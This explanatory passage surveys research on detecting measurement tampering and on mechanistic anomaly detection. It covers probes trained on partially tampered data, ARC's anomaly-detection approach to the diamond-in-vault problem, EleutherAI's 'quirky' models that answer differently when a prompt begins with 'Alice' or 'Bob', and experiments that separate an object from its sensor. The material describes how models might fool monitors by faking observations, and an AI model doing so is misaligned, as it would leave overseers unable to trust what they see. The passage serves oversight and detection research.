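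The researchers first trained language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements, then tried to extract the true outcome from the models' activations. The most successful method overall relied on partial tampering, where a robber falsifies some measurements but not others. The measurements then disagree, so a probe can learn to separate these examples from trusted ones. The researchers hoped that the probe would also respond to tampering that falsified every measurement.

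Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond dataset. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, and some probes trained on trusted examples ranked fake positives above real ones. The tampering probe also beat the baselines on text properties but fell well short of a probe trained on the true outcomes. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues point out that the last two datasets lack failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence. They also wrote the discrepancies into the data themselves, so no model was trying to avoid detection.

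The method's success may therefore depend on what tampering usually looks like. A follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, argues that tampering should be easier to detect than other hidden knowledge, because failed attempts leave traces and faked measurements agree for a different reason from genuine ones. But it also says that the researchers had found no precise definition of measurement tampering.

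The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* builds a strategy on the second of these ideas. You find the normal reason why the diamond appears to stay in the vault, then check whether the same reason applies to a new case. This avoids having to decide which state is about the diamond. However, an unfamiliar way of really protecting the diamond could also look abnormal.

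Later experiments had mixed results. EleutherAI trained models to answer accurately if a prompt began with "Alice" and by an unreliable rule of thumb if it began with "Bob". A simple detector of abnormal activity could distinguish the two cases with an average score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But detection was much worse on most tasks when EleutherAI replaced the model, Mistral 7B, with Llama 3.1 8B. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many detectors and found none that worked across all models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports a method that can distinguish several abnormal mechanisms within one model.

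### Experiments that separate the object from the sensor

If a state has always occurred with both the diamond and the picture of it, the obvious test is to separate the two. The predictor takes in a plan as well as a video, so a tester can compare two plans that lead to the same predicted video, one that keeps the diamond safe and one that fakes the picture after a theft. If the state differs between them, it can't be about the picture alone. The Alignment Research Center describes such pairs, in which only the direct translator's answers differ.

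The opposite result is harder to interpret, because the experiment shows what a state responds to, which may not be what the state is about. A guard who watches a perfect fake recording believes that the diamond is there. This belief follows the screen, but it is still about the diamond. Any system with only one source of information will follow that source, even when it is wrong.

A better experiment also includes evidence of the tampering. Once the guard learns that the recording is fake, he stops believing that the diamond is there but still believes that the screen shows one. If a network's state switches off when the input reveals the tampering, that is evidence that the state is about the diamond, and if it stays on, it is more likely to be about the picture. We can't run this test on the bacterium, because it has no second source of information that could reveal that somebody is holding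 a magnet nearby.

The tester also has to find the right state. As with the networks that closed brackets, changing a state is more informative than reading it with a probe, because *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that a probe may rely on features that are only correlated with the concept. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses a similar idea to separate wrong readings from real changes in a set of data. A real change in temperature has further effects, but a thermometer's misreading doesn't alter the things that the real temperature affects. Likewise, switching off a state about the diamond should change the predictor's forecast of what a jeweller would find in the vault, while switching off a state about the picture should change only the forecast of the video.

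These experiments work only for tampering that the tester knows how to produce. Each one rules out a particular nearer link, such as the video or an ordinary viewer's opinion of it, but the state may still be about a more careful viewer's opinion.

If the diamond is present in training exactly when the picture shows it, the training history does not determine whether the state is about the diamond or the picture, just as the frog's history did not determine whether its state was about flies or dots. Balthazar points out that even a capacity for colour constancy would not settle the question if a species had always lived under constant lighting and so had never used it.

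The network's present structure may still determine whether the state is about the diamond or the picture. Two networks with identical training records could respond differently to their first evidence of tampering, and that difference exists before anybody tests for it. If a network has no second source of information and nothing it does would distinguish the diamond from the picture, we can only go by what the state is used for. The owner needs it to be about the diamond, but the search selects plans only by whether the video looks good.
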